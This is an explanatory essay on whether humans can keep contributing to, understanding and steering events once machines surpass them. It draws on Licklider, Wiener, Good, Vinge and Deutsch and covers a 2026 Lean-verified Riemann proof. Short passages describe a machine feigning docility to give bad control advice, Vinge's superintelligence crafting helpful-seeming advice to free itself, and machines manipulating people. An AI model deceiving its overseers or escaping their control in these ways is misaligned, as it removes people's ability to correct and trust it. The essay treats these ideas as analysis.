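# Can humans remain participants once machine intelligence exceeds human understanding?

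## What would it mean to remain a participant?

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. None exists as of November 2026, but mathematicians and computer scientists have asked since the late 1950s what place people would have in a world with one. Much of that discussion concerns survival. A narrower question is whether people would still shape what happens or only watch it, even if everyone survived and lived comfortably.

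A participant contributes to what happens, understands enough to do so on purpose, and has the authority to change its course. A spectator is affected by events and may follow them closely, but has no influence over them through their own judgment. Most people are a bit of both in most of what concerns them, so it helps to consider the parts of participation separately.

### Contribution, comprehension and authority

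A person contributes when their work or judgment changes the result. The natural test is whether the result would be different without them. This test is a little crude, because removing one voter from a national election almost never changes the winner, yet it would be odd to conclude that the voters contributed nothing. To test a group's contribution, one has to remove the whole group.

Comprehension means knowing enough to act on purpose, which takes less knowledge than the word suggests. For example, a driver who cannot explain combustion still knows what the brake does and where the road goes.

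Authority is the power to change or stop the course of events. To tell whether someone has it, one has to ask what would happen if they said no, since an official title does not settle it.

People can hold each of these in part, and can hold one without the others, as five familiar cases show.

| | Contribution | Comprehension | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess fan at a match | None | Often considerable | None |
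| Airline passenger | None to the flying | Little about flying, enough about the journey | Whether to board, and where to go |
| Patient who consents to surgery | The decision to go ahead | Partial, and mostly from the surgeon | Strong until the anaesthetic |
| Small shareholder | Some capital, a sliver of a vote | Usually thin | Only together with others |
| Constitutional monarch | A signature, private advice | Often good | Large on paper, almost none in use |

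Understanding alone does not make someone a participant. A grandmaster watching from the audience who sees the winning move before the player does has no more effect on the game than a child who does not know the rules.

An airline passenger has no part in flying the plane, but she chose the destination. Most people are happy to control the ends and leave the means to others. This is reasonable because passengers can choose rival airlines, investigators examine accidents, and regulators can ground a fleet. Without these checks, passengers would have to rely more on faith.

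The position people might hold towards a more capable machine is closest to that of a patient facing surgery. The surgeon knows far more about the operation, but the patient still decides, because she knows better than the surgeon what she wants from the years ahead. However, she relies on the surgeon to understand the operation. If he gives a slanted account of the risks, she still formally consents, but without understanding most of what she is agreeing to. A second opinion guards against this if someone competent and independent is available to give one.

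Shareholders have authority only when they pool their votes. The owners of half the company can remove the board, but someone with a hundred shares cannot. She can sell her shares, which protects her from what the company does but gives her no say in it.

The monarch has the reverse problem. Every law needs the royal signature, but no British monarch has withheld it since 1708. A monarch who refused today would be more likely to lose the power than to stop the law. People who kept a formal veto over machines, but never dared to use it or never knew when to, would be in much the same position. We therefore learn little from hearing that there is "a human in the loop" unless we also know which of the three components that human holds.

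### One person's life and the course of history

"Can humans remain participants?" combines two questions. The individual question is whether a person's life follows their own choices, and the collective one is whether humans together steer history.

Humans can collectively decide what happens even when most individuals have little say, and the reverse is also possible. Under absolute rulers, humans decided the large events, but most subjects had no say in anything beyond their village. There could also be a world where people choose their own towns, friends, faiths and pastimes, but no human influences which research goes ahead, what gets built or who goes to war. Showing that individuals would be free in such a world does not show whether humans would collectively have any say in its direction.

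It would be unfair, though, to set a collective standard that people have never met. No one has ever controlled the course of history. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described science as a process of control so long that fifty years in it are like a day in one person's life. The individual scientist can take in only a small part of it, and can only partly check whether it still serves the ends he cares about. Markets and states are no easier to survey. A more workable standard is that when enough people come to think a course is bad, they can find out why and change it before the damage is final. People took lead out of petrol in this way, though decades late.

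### Knowing, checking and handing over

Understanding is grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it, predict from it and adapt it to new cases. Verification is establishing that a result is correct, with or without understanding why. Anyone told that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can confirm it with a pencil in a minute without learning how to factor another number. The machine-made proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, confronted mathematicians with this gap between verification and understanding in November 2026.

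A participant needs to know what the options are, what each would probably lead to, and how far to trust the sources of that information. A minister can decide on a vaccine programme with this kind of comprehension, even though she does not understand the immunology and has not verified the trials herself.

Oversight means watching what a system does, judging whether its behavior is acceptable, and being able to correct or stop it. An overseer can fail at any of these separately. A guard may watch every camera feed without knowing what a break-in would look like, and an inspector may rightly condemn a bridge but nobody closes it.

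Delegation is letting another decide on one's behalf while keeping the power to take the decision back. Handover is giving up decisions in a way that nobody can in practice reverse. Delegation can become handover without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a company lets software keep its accounts, and ten years later nobody at the company, and few people anywhere, can do the work. The contract still allows the company to switch the software off, but the company can hardly use that right. Whether an arrangement is delegation or handover therefore depends on what people will be able to do later, which the original agreement may not show.

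### Where the question comes from

The classic case for partnership between people and computers, J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), already treated the partnership as temporary. Licklider, a psychologist, had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on finding data, converting it, plotting graphs and otherwise getting into a position to think. He admitted that he was his only subject, but he based a division of labour on the result. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Under this division, people keep all three components of participation.

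But Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only that there would be "a fairly long interim" of joint work before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He qualified even his claim that people would set the goals, saying they would do so "at least in the early years".

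The caution follows from his argument. He thought the pair would work well because people are flexible and slow, while computers are fast, exact and rigid. If machines become flexible too, anyone who wants to keep the human needs a different reason. Licklider had also seen a poor version of the partnership. In some large control systems of his day, engineers had aimed at full automation and fallen short. The operators who remained mainly did what nobody had managed to automate, so they contributed to the system but hardly participated in any other way. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines".

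Wiener's article appeared two months after Licklider's and is more pessimistic. He argued that people can lose control of a machine no cleverer than they are because it is faster. He granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but if they understand it only after it has finished its task, their criticism comes too late to matter. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed to maximize output. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

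He drew a comparison from neurology that fits the three components well. A paralysed patient cannot stand because he cannot move, while a patient with ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An operator who has a working off switch but does not know when to press it is like the patient with ataxia, because he has the authority but lacks the comprehension.

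Designers can make machines wait for people, but the machines then lose much of the speed for which people wanted them. Waiting also doesn't answer another of Wiener's arguments. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A clever Greek slave in a Roman household, for example, must often have dominated the master he was supposed to obey. The master in this example still gives every order, but the slave's judgment determines what the orders are.

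The statistician I. J. Good took it for granted that machines would surpass humans. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Whether this ended in utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled it, but Good did not treat the handover as a reason to stop. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) claimed at the outset that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

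Much depends on that proviso, because it leaves people relying on the machine for advice about how to control it, like a patient who can get information only from the surgeon. A machine that only seemed docile could give bad advice that looked as sound as a docile machine's, and people who had to ask in the first place would be badly placed to tell the difference.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought the proviso would fail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He argued that such a machine would be no more a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He also doubted that people could confine it, because a machine that thought a million times faster than they did would have years of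 its own time to devise advice that seemed helpful but would also set it free.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind that Wiener's argument does not separate. A "weakly" superhuman mind is like a human mind but runs faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind is better in kind. To show that speed alone is not enough for the second, he remarked that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would probably not reach a human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Slowing the machine down would help people follow a weakly superhuman mind, but not a strongly superhuman one, whose thinking would be beyond them at any speed.

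His own hope for participation was what he called intelligence amplification, joining people and computers so closely that the people become superhuman. He wrote that this "allows our participation", but on reflection he could not call it clearly safer, and a reviewer had pointed out to him that it might create a sinister elite. For people who stayed as they were, the best he could suggest was kind treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being masters, which would give them roughly the standing of the constitutional monarch.

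### How far machines had come by late 2026

In 2026 the newsletter Telling the Future revisited Vinge and Good and wrote that people would soon no longer be "the most capable or intelligent actors". A reader asked in reply which capabilities this meant.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that people have also done and estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. In METR's original series, this length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but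 models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, but that experts in the field still think they are worse than top forecasters on conditional ones, such as what will happen to the stock market if a particular party wins. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold, so time horizons need careful interpretation.

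Experts disagree about when, or whether, machines will exceed people generally. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, brought its dates forward in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI researchers with the best human team in the world. Before METR's report, even the most bullish of these forecasters had given such a researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*,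 puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent.

Automating AI research is also narrower than exceeding people generally, and Zvi distinguishes it from the ability to do all digital tasks. The evidence behind the dates is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks whose success can be checked automatically, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply. He thinks the gap between the charts and real work grew from June to October.

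## Are there things a machine could grasp and people never could?

Vinge thought that people could not understand a strongly superhuman mind however fast they thought, just as a faster dog could not reach human insights. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, denies that such a mind is possible. He thinks that people, unlike dogs, have crossed a threshold beyond which they can understand any explanation. If he is right, people who fall behind a machine can catch up, given enough time and the right tools. Otherwise, machines might one day act on reasons that nobody could explain to the people affected.

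### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch made the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and went through it again with the podcaster Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*. It has five premises:

1. An explanation is a kind of information.
2. Physical objects can process information in only one basic way, the step-by-step computation that Alan Turing described. A general-purpose computer can do any such processing if it has the right program, enough memory and enough time.
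3. The human brain is a general-purpose computer in this sense.
4. So a person can go through any chain of steps that another mind can go through, unless memory or time runs out.
5. People can add to their memory and speed, as they have done for thousands of years with writing and now do with computers.

Deutsch concludes that people can in principle understand anything that any other mind can. He calls people "universal explainers" and expects that thinking machines would be universal explainers too, differing from people only in knowledge, speed and memory.

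The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might have brains specially adapted to ideas that human brains cannot hold. Deutsch replied in *David Deutsch*, a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that any specialised piece of brain is itself only a computer. He argued that an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would do the same job, so people could add the missing part. He concedes that nobody could solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe, and that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable. But he thinks that if a law of physics contained a function nobody could evaluate, people could still name the function and study its properties.

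The weakest step in Deutsch's argument that people can explain anything is the one from carrying out a computation to understanding it. In the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, one reader remarked that with unlimited paper and time he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without being able to say anything sensible about the result. Another argued that when a person solves a problem with a pencil, the understanding may belong to the pair and not to the person. Someone defended Deutsch by pointing out that he treats explaining as more than computing. But if it is, the fact that brains can compute anything no longer shows that they can explain anything.

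Patel raised a more practical objection. Over a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, meaning they cannot reliably total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, because what they lack is "software", meaning knowledge and culture. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. That may be true, but someone who never learns Mandarin, for whatever reason, has to rely on an interpreter.

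### McGinn's closed minds and Chomsky's mysteries

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are real and not supernatural. McGinn argued that people are closed in the same way to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, and examining the brain shows only tissue and signals. He concluded that some theory explains the link between the brain and consciousness, but that human minds cannot reach it.

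McGinn took the general idea partly from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. Chomsky's example is a rat that can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered fork. The rat can run the maze and wants the food, but it can't grasp the rule. Chomsky holds that the built-in structure that helps a creature learn some things quickly also limits what else it can learn.

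Deutsch rejects all views of this kind, arguing that to suppose a realm only superhuman minds could explain is as arbitrary as appealing to the supernatural. This argument does not apply to McGinn, who holds that consciousness has an entirely natural explanation that human minds are too limited to grasp. Deutsch would do better to say that people, unlike monkeys, have reached the threshold. The dispute then depends on whether there is a single threshold, which neither man has proved or disproved. Deutsch infers that there is one from the theory of computation, but that theory covers the running of programs and leaves open which ideas a brain can come up with or take in.

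McGinn's evidence is also thin. He relies heavily on how baffling consciousness seems, and admits that a long record of failure is only suggestive. He mentions that John Locke thought the true science of matter was forever beyond people, and that Locke now looks wrong. Locke was presumably just as sincerely baffled as McGinn, so bafflement is weak evidence that a problem is permanently beyond us. The philosopher Diana Pérez has also examined McGinn's arguments based on the idea that the mind consists of separate modules, and finds them inconclusive.

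Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish between having a true theory of something and grasping that theory intuitively. Someone can fully grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, although it is false. People might also have a true theory that none of them can grasp. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn overlooks this possibility when he infers from people's failure to make sense of consciousness that they can never state the right theory of it.

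Machines make this case a practical possibility. A monkey has nobody to tell it about electrons, but people might receive a correct theory from a machine, test its predictions and build things with it, and still not see why it is true. The Riemann proof put mathematicians in roughly this position. People could then verify a theory without understanding it, so even if McGinn is right about closure, they would not have to be ignorant of the facts.

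### Within reach in principle, out of reach in practice

Some truths may fall between Deutsch's position and McGinn's: nothing in human nature prevents people from grasping them, but nobody ever will. Consider a proof a trillion symbols long. A person who read one symbol a second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years to finish it. People can share the work of checking such a proof much more easily than the work of understanding it. If eight billion people divided it up, they could read it in a little over two minutes, but each would see only about 125 symbols and none would know how the argument goes.

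Proofs of this kind are mathematically guaranteed to exist. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced a result now known as his speed-up theorem. It concerns two formal systems, one of which is stronger because it also covers collections of the other's objects. Some theorems that both systems can prove have short proofs in the stronger system and only enormously long ones in the weaker. For any rule a computer could calculate, such as squaring the length of the short proof or raising two to the power of it, some theorem's shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than the result.

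A related sentence, "This sentence has no proof in ordinary arithmetic shorter than a trillion symbols," shows how this can happen. If it were false, it would have such a proof, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic proves no falsehoods, the sentence is true. Arithmetic can also prove it by listing every string of symbols up to that length and checking that none is a proof of it, but this takes far more than a trillion symbols. The argument above takes only a few lines because it assumes that arithmetic proves no falsehoods. Arithmetic cannot prove that assumption, because Gödel showed that it cannot prove its own consistency.

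This seems to favour Deutsch, because a person who cannot get through the long proof can learn one new idea and read the short one. But someone has to find the idea, and people have to decide whether to trust it. If a machine proposed a powerful new assumption that shortened a thousand proofs, people could not use only what they already accepted to confirm that it was safe. They would have to judge it by its consequences and by whether it made sense to them, as mathematicians have always done with axioms. The machine would face a limit too, because the stronger system has its own theorems whose proofs are too long to manage.

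Some processes may have no shortcut. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to go through its steps. His standard example, Rule 30, starts with one black cell in a row of white ones. A simple rule then sets the colour of each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. The pattern soon looks random, and Wolfram holds that anyone who wants the millionth row has to work out the rows before it. He bases this largely on experiments, not a proof.

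People know exactly how Rule 30 works and still cannot predict what it will do. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram claims that even the swirling of the atmosphere is computation as sophisticated as that of human minds. If so, complexity beyond human comprehension is common. In *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), he applies this to a neural network with random settings. He says that its raw computation is as sophisticated as a trained network's, but that people can't make sense of it because it resembles nothing their own brains do. So people's inability to follow a machine does not in itself show that the machine has grasped something deep.

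The philosopher Paul Humphreys named this practical kind of ignorance epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that matter to its result. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature they are. A climate simulation is opaque to the scientists who run it because nobody can follow its billions of operations, even though people wrote every line of the program. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004) and later work, Humphreys argued that this has put science in an "anthropocentric predicament", in which scientists must evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities using only those abilities.

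His definition fits the middle position because it is relative to a person and a time. A process that is opaque today may become clear when someone finds a better description of it. Opacity also varies widely in degree. The scientists know what their simulation is meant to represent, which equations it uses and what would count as a bad result, so they can understand enough to act on purpose even if they know almost none of its individual steps.

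### Is there anything to understand in a mate in 549?

In some chess endgames, the machine's answer is certainly right and people know all the rules. An endgame table lists every position with a small number of pieces and the result of perfect play from each. The computer builds the table backwards, starting with all the checkmates, then finding the positions from which a player can force one in a single move, then in two, and so on until it finds no more. The tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, cover more than 400 trillion positions.

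In 2012 programmers using a supercomputer at Moscow State University completed tables that give the number of moves to mate for nearly all seven-piece chess endings. The longest forced win found takes 549 moves. This win would seldom count in an ordinary game, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A strong player can see no progress for most of the sequence. No known principle explains why one king move keeps the win and a king move to an adjacent square does not, or why one winning move leads to mate nine moves sooner than another.

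On one view, there is nothing there to understand. The table records brute facts, which hold because of the whole tree of possible moves, and a smarter mind would find no more reason in them than people do. Asking why the move works would be like asking why the billionth digit of pi is what it is.

That is probably right about many of the moves, but it goes too far as a general claim. The rules of chess fit on a page and imply the entire table, so in one sense everybody already has a short explanation. People lack a quick route from the rules to the move, such as the idea "cut off the king", that would save them from searching. Nobody has ruled out such ideas for the 549-move win. If a program much smaller than the table could play these endings almost perfectly with little searching, that would be good evidence that such ideas exist.

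For over a century, chess players believed that a lone knight could hold a certain fortress against two bishops. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, computed the table for this ending and found that the bishops win, though it can take them 66 moves. The moves looked strange at first, but John Nunn, a grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, later studied tables of this kind and wrote books that turned parts of them into advice a player can use. He was able to explain a good part of the five-piece endings, but people may not be able to do the same with seven pieces.

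David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, has asked the same question about superhuman skill in general. A machine might do better than people because it has concepts they lack, or because it searches further with similar concepts. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, it was unclear whether the move was impossible to understand in a Go expert's terms or belonged to a style that people could learn.

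The answer affects how worried people should be. Deep search gives results that nobody can follow, but it also takes a machine a lot of computation, because the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. It works in chess endgames with seven pieces, but trying every combination would be hopeless for designing a new virus. New concepts take little computation to use once a machine has them, so they could carry it much further ahead of people. But a teacher can also pass concepts on. People would be worst off if the machine's concepts were powerful and human minds could not take them in, which is what McGinn calls closure.

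A little evidence suggests that people can be taught some machine concepts. *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (72news.ru, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review excerpt from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins, describes work by Been Kim of Google DeepMind. Kim picked out several concepts in the chess program AlphaZero that were new to people, checked that a weaker network could learn them, and then showed grandmasters positions from games that used them. The grandmasters became better at solving such puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood what the machine was doing. However, Kim's test on the weaker network selected the concepts that were easiest to teach, so we cannot infer from the result what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. She also accepts that a scientist, unlike a chess player, would hardly be satisfied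 with solving problems without being able to explain the method to colleagues.

The same article quotes the physicist Mario Krenn, who expects computers to produce results in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this unacceptable in a subject whose purpose is to understand things from first principles. He proposes that tools, possibly AI systems themselves, break such results into parts that people can manage. This would work for a long argument with a sensible structure, but it would do little for the 549-move win, where each part is already as simple as it could be.

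### What a superintelligence could not know

Some limits apply to every mind. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that no intellect could know every force and position at one instant, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed would let a vast enough intellect calculate the whole future. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out perfect measurements, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is worthless. Weather simulations do well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on local historical averages.

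Better measurement extends forecasts of a chaotic system surprisingly little. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring a thousand times more accurately then adds about ten days, and adding another ten requires measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important parts of human behavior unpredictable too, which might make it harder for a machine to manipulate people over long periods. They admit that nobody yet knows how much chaos in single neurons affects what people do.

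Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made two good objections. One is that intelligence is for acting, and people can build houses that withstand weather they cannot predict. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball where he can control it, so he does not have to predict its chaotic bounces. A machine could likewise control people without precise forecasts of what they will do, as human manipulators already do. The other objection is that a mind can fall far short of knowing everything and still be far above human level. One reader imagined trillions of copies of clever, conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed. Such a group would not be omniscient, but people could not compete with it.

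Chaos therefore limits how far ahead a machine can plan without checking and correcting its plan, but it does not enable people to understand everything the machine can. Chaos also gives people a reason to doubt any machine's exact prediction of how a society will look in fifty years.

### Chiang's interpreters

Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", which *Nature* published in 2000, imagines a future in which ordinary people can no longer contribute to science. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years, because "metahumans", people whose brains were altered before birth, have surpassed everyone else. Metahumans share their findings directly from brain to brain, over a digital link that ordinary people cannot use. Some human scientists have left the profession. The others interpret metahuman work by puzzling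 over rough translations of papers, taking devices apart to learn the principles behind them, and observing laboratories from a distance.

Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* similarly expects AI to shift human scientists from creation to excavation. The essay claims that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret, but one of its own examples, the diabetes drug metformin, suggests otherwise. Millions of people have taken metformin over some 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors could use it because trials had shown what it does. Chiang's human scientists also live among useful products of a science they cannot follow. They no longer contribute to research or understand most of it, and the editorial is largely an attempt to persuade them that their remaining work is worth doing.

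The story also challenges Deutsch's last premise, that people can always supplement their brains. In Chiang's world the supplement works only on an embryo whose brain has not begun to form, so it comes too late for the adults who read the journal. Parents who choose it for a child must either let the child grow up to be incomprehensible to them or keep the child away from other metahumans, whose company the child needs. By the time of the editorial, almost no parents choose the supplement.

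## What happened when mathematics got a proof that no one understood?

In November 2026 number theorists did work much like that of Chiang's interpreters. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website claiming that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, and he published no paper that a person could read. The next day specialists in checking such code certified it as correct, although nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain all of it.

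### The problem, and the months before the proof

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8 per cent of the numbers up to a million. A smooth formula predicts the count well. For a million it gives about 78,628 primes, and the true number is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of these errors to the zeta function, which starts out as an infinite sum:

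$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

The sum settles on a value only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every other complex number except 1. (A complex number has a real and an imaginary part, like the two coordinates of a point on a map.) The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that those other points all have real part 1/2. If so, the error in the prime count up to *x* grows only slightly faster than the square root of *x*. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out an exact limit on the error, assuming the conjecture is true. When *x* is a million, the limit is about 550 and the actual error is 130.

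Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis. Many mathematicians had proved theorems by assuming that it, or a more general version, was true. A correct proof removes the need for that assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

Machines had been getting closer for some months. In August Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but found a new result about the zeta function along the way. The September results concerned another famous prize problem, which asks whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down in finite time. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted proofs that this can happen for some equations of this kind if a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. OpenAI announced the same day that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with such a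 force. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI wrote out all its results in Lean, the language Alpöge later used for the Riemann proof, and Buckmaster held back one of his own results because the Lean check had not finished. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web counted 722, and Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, counted 719. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned the rest could contain errors. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof starts with a result OpenAI announced that same day and ends on 16 November.

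### What the checker checked

Lean lets people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check each step. A large part of the program translates what the user types into a very basic logical language, and a much smaller part, the kernel, then checks that every step follows the rules. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing anything about its business.

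Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Claude and Lean's kernel are very different kinds of software. Claude is statistical, while the kernel is an older type of program that applies fixed rules. Claude makes mistakes and Lean might too, but this difference means that using one to check the other isn't circular. If Claude had used an unjustified step to get past a difficulty, the kernel would have rejected it.

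Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had published four questions on 12 November that people should ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit some flaw in Lean? *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint certificate of 21 November, answers yes to the first three and no to the last. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative both endorsed the certificate.

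People have to answer the first question themselves, because a checker can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top of a file, not that this statement is the famous problem. Suppose someone had stated the hypothesis only for the region where the infinite sum settles on a value. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement would be true but worthless, and Lean would still accept a proof of it.

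Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line. It means that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof. So Alpöge did not write the statement himself, and experts had looked it over before anyone had a proof to defend.

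Machines can do most of the work of answering the other three questions. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in it was Mathlib's. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof, one of them in under half an hour. Using several kernels matters because kernels have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug from that summer that briefly let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof have themselves been formally proved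 unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero", and it is hard to see a reason to disagree.

The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed the generalized version, and according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland's checks confirm it for all Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that track primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 19, where each prime leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The proof does not settle similar conjectures about wider families of functions.

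### How long is it really?

Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the code's length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read it.

The page counts reported for the proof are worthless. Alpöge first wrote that he had released only code because a machine-written English version ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he apologised for the confusion and said the figure was a joke he had not expected anyone to take literally, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, then gave the true length as 60,000 pages, but seems to have misread the post. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, which has a fuller account of it, attributes the 60,000 pages to a joke about a different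 project.

The joke had been the official reason for the missing paper. In the later post, Alpöge gave a different one. He had not wanted to attach a "slop" write-up to this problem and did not think he could produce anything readable. His reasons account for the lack of a good explanation by November, but they don't establish whether anyone could write one.

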